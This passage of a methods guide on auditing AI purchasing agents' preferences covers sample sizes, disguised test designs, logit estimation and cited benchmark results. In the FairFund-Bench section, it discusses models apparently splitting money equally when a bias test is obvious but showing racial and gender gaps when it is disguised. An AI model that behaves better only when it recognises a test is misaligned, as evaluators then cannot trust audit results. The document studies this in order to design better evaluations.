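| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
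| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

The average absolute effect across the four columns was about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 points for the models. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the product shown first, so other factors could have little effect on its choices.

The gap between models and people is large, but the human figures are rough. Only the effect of nudges was statistically significant for people. They also used a simpler interface than the agents did. Differences in taste among the 30 people may make any one cue look weaker than it is for each of them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the effect sizes may not hold for current agents.

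Two further versions of the experiment show why matching is useful. The first gave the products equal ratings, which made price matter much more. Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30 to 93 points. The researchers then used ABxLab to display equal prices for the same pairs, and the advantage of the originally cheaper product largely disappeared across models. The agents had evidently been responding to the displayed price rather than to something else cheap products have in common. With both ratings and prices equal, the average effect of nudges on Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 56 points.

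When the request included a sentence about the user's tight budget, price dominated the agents' choices and other cues lost most of their influence. The evaluator should therefore keep the instructions in the brief fixed while varying the menus.

### How many menus

The number of menus depends on the smallest leaning worth finding. Suppose the company would want to know if its agent picked Alder 55 percent of the time when nothing but the name favoured it. The evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting such a leaning, which is called the power of the test, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, counting leanings in either direction. The required number of independent menus is

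$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.8416\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 783.$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.8416 sets the power. With 783 menus, the evaluator would conclude that the agent leans towards Alder if it picked Alder at least 419 times.

Smaller leanings take many more menus to detect. Detecting a 60 percent share takes 194 menus, while detecting a 51 percent share takes about 19,600. The 100 orders in the first example would have had only about a 17 percent chance of detecting a 55 percent leaning. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a similar formula for comparing two models and concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. An evaluator who tests many attributes at once needs a stricter threshold and therefore more menus.

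If the evaluator shows each menu in both orders, the two answers together count as one observation. The 783 menus then take 1,566 runs, though averaging the two answers usually adds some precision.

Running a single menu many times cannot show whether an agent's choices reflect a general preference or something peculiar to that menu, such as an odd price or a phrase in one of the descriptions. If the agent picked Alder in 65 percent of 783 runs, the margin of error would be only about 3 points, but the result would apply only to that menu. More runs would not solve this problem, because each one would repeat the same peculiarity.

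Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty. With *N* menus and *K* answers to each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\text{variance between menus}}{N} + \frac{\text{average variance within a menu}}{N K}.$$

Increasing *K* shrinks only the second term. With a single menu, *N* is 1, so the first term stays at its full size, and the evaluator can't estimate it without a second menu to compare.

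*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a standard formula for the loss. If there are *m* answers per menu and the correlation between answers to the same menu is *ρ*, the evaluator divides the total number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* to find how many independent answers they are worth. Suppose the agent's chance of picking Alder varies between menus with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. For choices near 50 percent, *ρ* is then 0.15² / 0.25 = 0.09, with these results:

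| Different menus | Answers to each | Total answers | Worth this many independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 783 | 1 | 783 | 783 |
| 142 | 10 | 1,420 | 785 |
| 78 | 10 | 780 | 431 |
| 1 | 783 | 783 | 11 |

Repetition is still useful when menus are hard to write and runs are cheap, as the second row shows. But under these assumptions, matching the information in 783 single answers takes at least 71 menus, however many times each is repeated.

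Evaluators often treat related answers as independent, a mistake that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, calls pseudoreplication. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculated that, in one measurement, treating every generated text as independent would have overstated its effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Software such as *evalci* (2026) avoids this by resampling whole groups of related answers when it calculates the margin of error.

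The benefit of repeating a question varies, so a pilot is the best guide to how many repetitions to use. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) studied repeated requests for brand recommendations and scored their reliability from 0 to 1. Across 250 questions, one or two answers per question were enough for a score of 0.8. Across five wordings of a single question about gifts, five answers each gave a score of only 0.27, with a margin of error that extended to zero. Żatuchin therefore withdrew an earlier recommendation of fixed numbers of runs, which had also rested partly on synthetic data included by mistake. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.

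Lowering the temperature would make the answers agree more often, but they would no longer describe the agent that the company uses. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

Whether one menu is enough also depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the company bought the same boxes from the same two offers every week, repeating that menu would be enough. But most companies want to know about orders they have not placed yet, and one menu is not enough for that.

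### Rating, ranking, choosing or dividing

An evaluator can ask the agent to rate each offer separately, rank several offers, choose one, or divide a sum among them. Ratings are simple to collect, but they don't order offers that receive the same rating. A ranking of five offers contains ten pairwise comparisons, although these are not independent. Choosing one offer is closest to what a purchasing agent does, but a single choice doesn't show how strong the preference is. Dividing a sum does show this, and it also lets the agent treat offers as equal.

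The formats can also produce different preferences. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that models gave items different scores when judging them separately than when judging them together. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose the safer of two gambles but ask a higher price to sell the riskier one. This can happen with pairs such as an 80 percent chance of $300 and a 20 percent chance of $1,200, which are both worth $240 on average.

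Language models can also rank two options one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. In an experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, each model saw 28 pairs of gambles. In separate sessions, it chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each. In the main version of the task, choices and prices implied opposite rankings 48 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 31 percent at the highest.

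Some disagreement between choices and prices is inevitable when answers vary at random. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble in 80 percent of sessions and prices it higher in 35 percent. Pairing the answers at random gives a disagreement rate of 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 59 percent. Even if we pair them to minimise disagreement, the rate is 80 − 35 = 45 percent. In the experiment, this minimum was 34 percent at the lowest reasoning setting and 27 percent at the highest, so random variation can't explain the result. Most of the disagreement also went in the same direction as in people, with the model choosing the safer gamble and pricing the riskier one higher.

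One possible reason is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the amount. Whatever the reason, an evaluator should test an agent in the format it will use at work. The box-buying agent places orders, so the evaluator should have it choose. If the company also has it score vendors for an annual review, the evaluator should test the scores separately.

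### What changed between formats in FairFund-Bench

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) systematically varies the format of an audit. It contains 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education costs. Lukk wrote five scenarios for each of these three needs, and five versions of each scenario that give different causes for the hardship. Each version appears eight times, with names suggesting each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Lukk modelled the appeals on 1.3 million real campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe.

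Fourteen models, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed three tasks. They rated the priority of single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked small groups of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the same groups.

The direction of the bias depended on the task. When rating single appeals, the models slightly favoured minority claimants over White claimants, by 0.09 points for Black, 0.06 for Hispanic and 0.05 for Asian claimants. When ranking appeals, they placed Asian claimants 0.07 positions behind White claimants on average. Hispanic claimants were 0.04 positions behind, a difference that could be due to chance, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants. An evaluator who used only one task could have reported a bias either for or against Asian claimants, depending on which task they chose.

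All of these effects are small. The models also rated appeals one at a time but ranked several at once, so either the task or the presence of competing claimants could have caused the reversal.

The models divided money very differently depending on how obvious the comparison was. In the transparent tests, where the appeals in a group were identical except for the names, the typical model gave every claimant the same amount in every group. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting the money equally in only about a third of the groups that compared races.

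In the disguised tests, the claimants also had different stories. The typical model split the money equally in only 2 percent of groups comparing races and 28 percent of groups comparing genders. The average gap between White claimants and the other racial groups was $121, compared with $36 in the transparent tests. For gender, the gap was $102, compared with $25.

These figures average the size of each model's gaps regardless of which group gained, so random variation alone would make them greater than zero. The amounts also vary more when the stories differ, so part of the rise from $36 to $121 may be noise. The sharp drop in equal splitting doesn't have this problem, and shows that the models treated the two kinds of test differently.

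The stated cause of need mattered far more than the names. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own decisions had caused it. Claimants who blamed their own decisions received $691 more than those who gave a stigmatized cause, such as drinking. Claimants with a stigmatized cause received $795 more if they mentioned a step towards recovery, though one model, Grok 4.20, raised this average with a difference of $3,508.

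These large effects appeared in all three tasks, so the benchmark could detect differences when the models responded to them. But the size of the effects depended on the instructions. In a smaller set of disguised tests, the gap between outside and self-inflicted causes was $165 for the typical model, and it rose to $381 when the models were asked who was most deserving.

### Disguising the test

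A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test because training has shaped how it answers that kind of question. Developers train models to avoid racial and gender bias, and a set of appeals that are identical except for the names looks very much like a bias test. A model can respond to that resemblance without any intention to deceive, and behave differently when the same names appear in ordinary work.

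Lukk suggests this explanation but does not claim to have proved it. The models may have detected that they were being tested, or they may have reproduced a pattern from bias tests in their training data. Equal splits may also have been right, since people with the same need arguably deserve the same amount, but that principle should also apply when the comparison is harder to see. The models split the money equally in only about 3 percent of transparent groups that varied the cause of need, so identical text alone does not explain the behaviour.

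A menu of identical box offers from Alder and Birch has the same weakness. A disguised test also varies the other attributes but balances them across menus. The table applies the arrangement Lukk used for race, a Graeco-Latin square, to four vendors. The offers, numbered 1 to 4, differ in price, delivery time and damage rate.

| Menu | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alder, offer 1 | Birch, offer 2 | Cedar, offer 3 | Elm, offer 4 |
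| B | Birch, offer 3 | Alder, offer 4 | Elm, offer 1 | Cedar, offer 2 |
| C | Cedar, offer 4 | Elm, offer 3 | Alder, offer 2 | Birch, offer 1 |
| D | Elm, offer 2 | Cedar, offer 1 | Birch, offer 4 | Alder, offer 3 |

Each of the four menus looks like an ordinary purchase. Across them, every vendor appears once with every offer and once in every position, and every offer appears once in every position. If the agent still chooses Alder more often than the other vendors over many such sets, neither the quality of Alder's offers nor its position can explain the difference. The agent should see each menu in a separate session, because the pattern becomes visible when the menus appear together.

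The arrangement works best if the effects are additive. If Alder's name helped only when its offer was cheap, four menus would be too few to show this, and the evaluator would need to test more combinations.

Disguise also reduces precision. When the offers are identical except for the name, an agent with a slight leaning is nearly indifferent, and each answer is as informative as possible. When the offers also differ in other ways, many choices become lopsided. If the agent typically picks one of two offers 80 percent of the time, *p*(1 − *p*) falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and the evaluator needs about 56 percent more menus for the same precision, or roughly 1,220 instead of 783. At 90 percent, the evaluator needs nearly three times the original 783. Lukk's benchmark used twice as many disguised groups as transparent ones for both race and gender.

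The evaluator can avoid much of this problem by making the differences offset each other. If the pilot found that the agent values a day at about $5, one vendor can offer the boxes for $405 in four days and the other for $400 in five. The offers look different, but the agent is close to indifferent between them, so a small preference for Alder's name can still change its choice.

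## Estimating the strength of a preference

The evaluator has a record of which offers the agent saw in the menus and which it took. To estimate from that record that, say, "Alder's name is worth $5,000 to this agent", the evaluator needs a model that links attributes to choices, usually the conditional logit.

Suppose the company's agent also buys packing machines, which cost around $80,000 and which Alder and Birch both sell. The evaluator fits a conditional logit to the agent's choices and gets three coefficients: −0.08 for each $1,000 of price, +0.40 for Alder's name and +0.30 for first position. The systematic part of an offer's utility is then

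$$V = -0.08\,p + 0.40\,a + 0.30\,f,$$

where *p* is the price in thousands of dollars, *a* is 1 if the offer comes from Alder and 0 otherwise, and *f* is 1 if the offer comes first in the menu and 0 otherwise.

### From random utility to choice probabilities

In the random utility model, option *i* has a total utility of $V_i + \varepsilon_i$, and the agent takes the option with the highest total. To get choice probabilities, we have to assume a distribution for the random terms $\varepsilon_i$. The conditional logit assumes they are independent and each follow the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value no greater than *x* is $\exp(-e^{-x})$.

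The derivation, which Dagsvik (2000) gives in *Probabilistic Models for Qualitative Choice Behavior*, starts by holding $\varepsilon_i$ fixed at some value *z*. Option *i* then beats option *j* if $\varepsilon_j$ is below $V_i - V_j + z$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-z}e^{V_j - V_i})$. Because the random terms are independent, the probability that *i* beats every other option is the product of these terms. We multiply that product by the density of $\varepsilon_i$ at *z*, which is $e^{-z}\exp(-e^{-z})$, and integrate over all values of *z*:

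$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-z}\exp\!\left(-e^{-z}K\right)dz, \qquad K = \sum_{j} e^{V_j - V_i}.$$

The sum *K* covers every option in the menu, including *i*, whose term comes from the density. Substituting $t = e^{-z}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}dt = 1/K$, so

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{V_j}}.$$

With two options, the probability of choosing each depends only on the gap between their utilities. If Alder and Birch charge the same for a machine and Alder is listed first, the gap is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, and the agent picks Alder 66.8 percent of the time. If Birch is listed first, the gap is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, and the agent picks Alder 52.5 percent of the time. If each is listed first equally often, the agent picks Alder in about 60 percent of these equal-price pairs.

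The evaluator estimates the coefficients from the recorded choices. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which finds the coefficients that make those choices most probable.

The choice of the Gumbel distribution matters little when there are two options. Normally distributed random terms give the probit model, whose predictions are almost the same as the logit's in most applications. With three or more options, the assumption that the random terms are independent matters more, because it leads to IIA. *Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman, 2023) presents the probit and the nested logit, which groups similar options, as ways around some of the conditional logit's limitations.

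We cannot infer the size of the random terms from choices alone. If we doubled every coefficient and also doubled the random terms, the agent would make the same choices. The 0.40 for Alder's name therefore measures the strength of the preference relative to the size of the random terms.

### When the answer is a single token

A language model gives each possible next token a score *u* and draws one token by a rule called softmax. At temperature *τ*, the probability of token *i* is

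$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

This is the conditional logit with $V_i = u_i/\tau$. Adding Gumbel noise multiplied by $\tau$ to each score and choosing the option with the highest total gives the same probabilities.

The identity is exact, but it holds for any scores, including scores that depend on a stray word in the prompt, so it can't show that the agent weighs price and vendor in a stable way. To show that, the evaluator has to check in the data that the scores follow the same weighted sum from one menu to the next.

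The identity also depends on the sampling settings. Some systems discard unlikely tokens before drawing, which breaks the identity, so Buchanan and Foster turned this off. They also added up the probabilities of tokens that stand for the same answer, such as "A" with and without a space before it. Some probability can still fall on tokens that are not valid answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, this was about a quarter of the total.

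When the scores are visible, as they are with open models, the evaluator doesn't need to sample answers. For each menu, one pass through the model gives the gap between the scores for "A" and "B", whereas measuring the gap of 0.70 to within 0.1 by sampling would take about 1,700 answers to the same menu. An ordinary linear regression of these gaps on the differences in price, vendor and position gives the coefficients. Temperature doesn't affect the regression, because the model applies it only after computing the scores. Since there is no sampling error, any scatter around the regression line comes from the weighted sum failing to describe the scores exactly.

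With a closed model, the evaluator usually has only the sampled answers and must estimate the strength of the preference from them by maximum likelihood. If the temperature is also unknown, the evaluator can't distinguish a low temperature from a large gap in scores.

An agent that reasons at length before choosing is different. Its final token depends on the reasoning text *r* that came before, so the probability of choosing option *i* is an average over all the texts it might have written:

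$$P(i) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(i \mid r).$$

Each term $P(i \mid r)$ has the softmax form, but an average of such terms generally does not. Suppose the agent's reasoning ends by recommending Alder in 60 percent of runs and Birch in the rest, and the final token nearly always follows the recommendation. An evaluator who read the token scores in a single run would find one vendor nearly certain, though the agent's preference across runs is 60 to 40. The evaluator has to repeat the whole run many times and fit the logit, as an approximation, to the final choices.

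Reasoning can also change the preference itself. Buchanan and Foster had four open models explain their reasoning before choosing between investments. Estimated risk aversion fell by more than 40 percent in two models and rose by about a quarter in the other two. Position had a larger effect in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first had the same effect as an extra 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and about 14 with it, calculated by dividing the position effect by the weight on return. An evaluator should therefore estimate an agent's preferences with reasoning switched on if the company uses the agent that way.

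### Putting a price on the vendor's name

Dividing the coefficient for Alder's name by the size of the price coefficient gives the trade-off rate:

$$W = \frac{0.40}{0.08} = 5 \text{ thousand dollars}.$$

If Alder charges $5,000 more than Birch, the preference for Alder's name offsets the price difference, and the agent picks each vendor half the time when their order is balanced. The agent will sometimes pay more than this break-even premium. At a $10,000 premium, it would still pick Alder 40 percent of the time, leaving position aside, compared with 31 percent if it had no preference for the name.

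The ratio also does not depend on the unknown noise. If every coefficient were three times as large, the agent would pick Alder in 73 percent of equal pairs instead of 60 percent, but the name would still be worth $5,000. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 language models choose hotel rooms in New York and fitted a logit to each model's choices. Models that weighed price heavily also tended to weigh guest reviews heavily, largely because they chose more consistently. The dollar value of a better review score, which is a ratio, was unrelated to consistency.

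A single dollar figure assumes that $1,000 matters as much on a cheap machine as on an expensive one. If the agent responds to percentage differences instead, as it may, the evaluator should use the logarithm of price. A name worth $5,000 on an $80,000 machine would then be worth $10,000 on a $160,000 one. Of the 21 models in Kireyev's study that clearly preferred lower prices, the dollar version fitted ten better, the logarithmic version fitted ten better, and the two versions tied on one.

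### An interval for the $5,000

Both numbers in the ratio are estimates. Suppose their standard errors are 0.08 for the vendor's name and 0.01 for the price. This would take roughly 730 independent choices if Alder charged $8,000 more in half the menus and $8,000 less in the rest. The delta method approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimate. If we ignore a small correlation between the two coefficients, it gives a standard error of

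$$\frac{1}{0.08}\sqrt{0.08^2 + 5^2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 1.18 \text{ thousand dollars}.$$

The 95 percent interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 1.18, or about $2,700 to $7,300.

Fieller's method avoids the straight-line approximation. For each possible value *W*, the evaluator tests whether 0.40 − 0.08*W* differs significantly from zero. The interval contains the values for which it does not, here $2,900 to $7,700. It extends further above the estimate than below it because decreasing the price coefficient raises the ratio more than increasing it by the same amount lowers the ratio.

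If the price coefficient is instead only −0.01, with the same standard errors, the name appears to be worth $40,000. This figure is almost meaningless, because the data can't rule out a price coefficient of −0.005, which would make it $80,000, or +0.005, which would make it −$80,000. The delta method gives an interval from −$40,000 to $120,000, which is wide but still wrongly suggests an upper limit. Fieller's method includes every value above about $12,000 and every value below −$40,000. The negative values correspond to an agent that likes high prices.

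Fieller's interval has two finite ends only when the price coefficient differs significantly from zero, so the evaluator should check that first. If it doesn't, the evaluator can still report that the agent picks Alder in about 60 percent of equal pairs, because that result doesn't depend on price.

An evaluator can also estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the recorded menus, refitting the model to each sample and measuring the spread of the ratios. Each draw should keep all the answers to one menu together, as Kireyev did with pairs of hotels. A ratio whose denominator is near zero will still be unreliable, because some of the samples will produce very large positive or negative values.

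### Risk aversion in twelve models

Buchanan and Foster's measure of risk aversion is a ratio of the same kind. In each trial, a model chose between two investments described only by their expected return *μ* and standard deviation *σ* (how much the return varies). Expected returns ran from 2 to 18 percent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 percent. The model had to answer with one letter, in a fresh session at a temperature of 1. In the main experiment, none of the twelve models reasoned before answering.

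They assumed that the utility of an investment is

$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

where *β* is the expected return that the model gives up to avoid one unit of risk, measured as the average squared return. A positive *β* means risk aversion. The log-odds of choosing one investment over another are *κ* times the difference in *V*, so *κ* shows how strongly the model responds to that difference.

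They read the scores of the seven open models directly. For the five closed models, they presented 400 menus in both orders and asked for 20 answers to each version.

| Model | Risk aversion (*β*) | Responsiveness (*κ*) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.039 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.284 |
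| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 1.482 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.003 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.003 | 0.311 |

The estimates of *β* differ by a factor of almost four. Suppose a safe investment has a 5 percent return and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and a risky one has a 10 percent return and a standard deviation of 30 percent. The break-even value of *β* is 5/875, or about 0.0057, so the first four models in the table would lean towards the safe investment and the other eight towards the risky one.

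The strength of these leanings depends on *κ*. Llama 3.1 8B is the second most risk-averse model, but it responds so weakly to the difference between the investments that it would choose the safe one only 53 percent of the time. Gemma 4 31B would choose the risky one about 84 percent of the time.

The standard errors of *β* are at most 0.0004, but they apply to only one wording of the question. When Buchanan and Foster put the same menus into a compact table, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. The estimate for Ministral 3 8B fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, while the one for Gemma 4 31B hardly changed. The order of the models by *β* is therefore less certain than the standard errors suggest, at least for the smaller ones.

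The estimates depended much less on the choice of menus. When Buchanan and Foster drew menus at random from the same range, *β* changed by at most 12 percent in the seven open models, while *κ* rose by 7 to 47 percent. Trade-off rates seem easier to reproduce than the raw coefficients behind them.

### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, applied the same approach to choices with more attributes. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms differed in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, free smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the order of the two rooms reversed.

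The table shows how much each model would pay per night, in Hong Kong dollars, for three of the attributes, with the original order first and the reverse order second. The last column comes from Masiero and colleagues' 2015 study of hotel guests.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
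| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

All three models valued the club and free cancellation more than people did, and the view less. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only for comparison, since there is no correct price for a view. Some of the models' figures are also unstable. Reversing the order cut Llama's value for the view by more than half and tripled GPT-4o's, so either number could mislead if reported alone.

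The values also depended on how the prompt described the attributes. When the researchers removed breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the club, the value of club access fell by roughly half in all three models. Adding a passage about celebrities' boats and beautiful sunsets roughly doubled the value of the view for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for the other two. An attribute's coefficient therefore includes the effect of its description. In an audit of the machine-buying agent, every vendor's offer should use the same wording.

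Telling the models about the user made the ratio unreliable. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated value for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night, almost 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Its estimated values for all six attributes rose by factors of 26 to 131, as we would expect if the weight on price had shrunk towards zero. When the researchers added three examples in which the user had chosen the more expensive room, the price coefficient became positive and the ratios became meaningless.

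When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the cheaper room. No finite price coefficient fits such data best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. Statisticians call this perfect separation. Such data can still limit the size of a preference. If the machine-buying agent always took the cheaper offer, even when Birch was only $500 cheaper than Alder, Alder's name would probably be worth less than $500 to it. Menus with smaller price gaps would make this estimate more precise.

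Both hotel studies ran their main experiments at a temperature of zero, where a model's answer to a given menu barely varies. The random term in the logit therefore mostly represents differences between menus that the weighted sum doesn't explain. A predicted probability of 60 percent for Alder means that the model would choose Alder in about 60 percent of similar menus, even though it would usually give the same answer each time it saw the same menu.

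Kireyev's larger study found even wider differences between models. At a room price of $250, one extra point on a ten-point review score was worth between $68 and $1,071 a night to the 20 models with reliable estimates. The highest value was about 16 times the lowest, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 24. Published estimates for people run from zero to about $61. Closely related models also differed, with values of $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Asking models to reason first lowered the value in all five models tested this way, in one case from $1,020 to $147.

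The study also estimated preferences for hotel chains, which are similar to the vendor preference in our example. Eleven of 23 models favoured all five chains over independent hotels with similar prices and quality. The largest effect was GPT-5.4's preference for Wyndham, which multiplied the odds of a booking by almost 9. When Kireyev added the hotel's neighbourhood to the statistical model, the multiplier fell to about 3.4. Much of the apparent preference for the brand was therefore a preference for its locations, and unrecorded attributes could explain some of the rest.

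### Trade-offs in an emergency department

A fitted model always produces a ratio, even when the attributes had almost no influence on the choices. The emergency-department study in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* shows how to detect such cases. Two versions of the open model Qwen3.5, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, chose between ways of running the department that differed in average waiting time and in the weekly opening hours of a minor-injuries unit. Shorter waits always required longer hours. Each model played a patient, a physician and an operations manager.

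The researchers fitted a logit model that controlled for presentation order. They calculated the weight on waiting time by dividing its coefficient by the sum of the coefficients for waiting time and opening hours. A weight of 1 means that only waiting time mattered, and a weight of 0 means that only opening hours did.

The researchers used 24 pairs of options to fit the model and another 31 to test its predictions, showing each pair in both orders. They then compared these predictions with those of a simpler model based only on which option came first. They scored both models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, recorded as 0 or 1.

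| Model and role | Weight on waiting (95% interval) | Reduction in Brier score (95% interval) | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 0.70 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.006 (−0.003 to 0.018) | 26% |
| 9B, physician | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.002 (−0.001 to 0.006) | 19% |
| 9B, operations | 1.00 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.002 (−0.011 to 0.017) | 23% |
| 27B, patient | 0.75 (0.71 to 1.00) | 0.075 (0.032 to 0.119) | 35% |
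| 27B, physician | 0.72 (0.67 to 1.00) | 0.009 (−0.030 to 0.048) | 29% |
| 27B, operations | 0.64 (0.58 to 0.80) | 0.071 (0.033 to 0.109) | 61% |

The fitted model predicted 86 to 90 percent of the smaller model's choices correctly, but the simpler model did exactly as well because both predicted the first option every time. The weight of 0.70 for the smaller model as a patient therefore provides almost no information about how it values waiting.

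Waiting time and opening hours clearly improved the predictions in only two of the six cases, when the larger model acted as a patient and when it acted as an operations manager. Even so, as a patient it made the same choice in both orders for only about a third of the pairs. A Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option its own score instead of deriving the score from the option's attributes, did not predict consistently better.

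Converting the weights into a trade-off rate makes them easier to judge. The study measured waiting in units of 15 minutes and opening time in units of 63 hours, so a weight *λ* means the agent would accept 4.2 × *λ*/(1 − *λ*) more opening hours a week to cut the average wait by one minute. This rate is about 7.5 hours for the operations manager, with an interval from 6 to 17. For the patient, it is about 12.6 hours, but the interval has no upper limit because it includes a weight of 1, which makes the denominator zero, and dividing by a price coefficient near zero causes the same problem.

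The evaluator of the machine-buying agent can similarly test whether adding Alder's name to a model with only price and position improves its predictions of the agent's choices on new menus. If it doesn't, the $5,000 estimate deserves little confidence.

### Rankings and divided budgets

The conditional logit can also describe a full ranking, if we treat it as a series of choices from whatever remains. The agent picks its favourite, then its favourite among the rest, and so on. For three offers, the probability of ranking Alder first, Birch second and Cedar third is

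$$\frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}+e^{V_C}} \times \frac{e^{V_B}}{e^{V_B}+e^{V_C}}.$$

If Alder, Birch and Cedar all charge the same price and Birch comes first in the menu, their utilities, leaving out the shared price, are 0.40, 0.30 and 0. The probability that the agent ranks Alder first, Birch second and Cedar third is 0.388 × 0.574, or about 22 percent, compared with 17 percent if it had no preferences.

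Rankings contain more information than first choices alone, as Dagsvik notes, so the evaluator needs fewer menus. But the formula assumes that the agent applies the same weights at every step of the ranking. An agent might instead compare the top candidates carefully and order the rest almost at random. The evaluator can test the assumption by estimating the weights separately from first places and from later places.

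If the agent divides a budget, the shares can replace probabilities. A share model sets each vendor's expected share to $e^{V_i}/\sum_j e^{V_j}$, so the logarithm of the ratio between two shares equals the gap in utility. If the agent gives Alder $600,000 of a $1 million budget and Birch $400,000, the gap is again about 0.41. This calculation fails when a vendor's share is zero, because zero has no logarithm. A fractional logit avoids the problem by fitting the shares directly.

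An agent that picks Alder in 60 percent of orders has the same utility gap as one that always gives Alder 60 percent of the budget, but the second agent may just be spreading the company's risk. Each budget split counts as one observation, however many dollars it involves.

### Preferences that vary between runs

So far, every coefficient has been a single number. A mixed logit lets the coefficients vary from run to run according to a distribution, and averages the logit probabilities over that distribution. A latent class model is a simpler version in which each run belongs to one of a few types, each with its own coefficients. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of research on AI agents as consumers, lists the mixed logit among the models that can approximate an agent's utility. Reusens and colleagues decided against a mixed logit because they fitted each language model separately,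 with a fixed prompt, and saw no reason for that language model's preferences to vary.

That seems right for a model that answers with one letter. An agent that reasons first is more likely to vary in its choices, since it may focus on price in one run and on the vendor's reputation in the next.

Suppose the machine-buying agent ignores the vendor's name in 80 percent of sessions and nearly always picks Alder in the other 20 percent. Leaving position aside, it would pick Alder in about 60 percent of equal pairs. The usual model would estimate a mild preference worth $5,000, although the agent has no preference in most sessions and a very strong one in the rest.

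If the offers are always equal, one choice per session isn't enough to detect a preference that varies between sessions. With five purchases per session, all five would go to Alder in about 22 percent of sessions if the preference varied, compared with 8 percent if it were mild and constant. However, an agent that can see its earlier orders may produce the same pattern by repeating them for consistency. It is safer to identify a feature that differs between sessions, such as the wording of the request, and estimate the coefficients separately for each version.

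### The average effect of an attribute

Conjoint studies often report an average effect instead of estimating utilities. For Alder's name, this is the share of Alder's offers that the agent chooses minus the share of Birch's offers that it chooses, averaged over all the menus. If the evaluator assigned the names at random, the difference is a valid estimate of the name's effect on those menus. It doesn't assume Gumbel noise, IIA or a weighted sum of attributes, so it remains valid if, for example, the agent uses the name only to break ties.

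The average effect of a vendor's name depends on the menus the agent is offered. When the two vendors charge the same, the machine-buying agent chooses 60 percent of Alder's offers and 40 percent of Birch's, an average effect of about 19 percentage points. If one vendor, chosen at random, always charges $40,000 more than the other, the agent buys from the cheaper vendor nearly every time, and the average effect of the name drops to about 3 points. The agent's coefficients are the same in both cases, as is the $5,000 price difference that would offset its preference for Alder.

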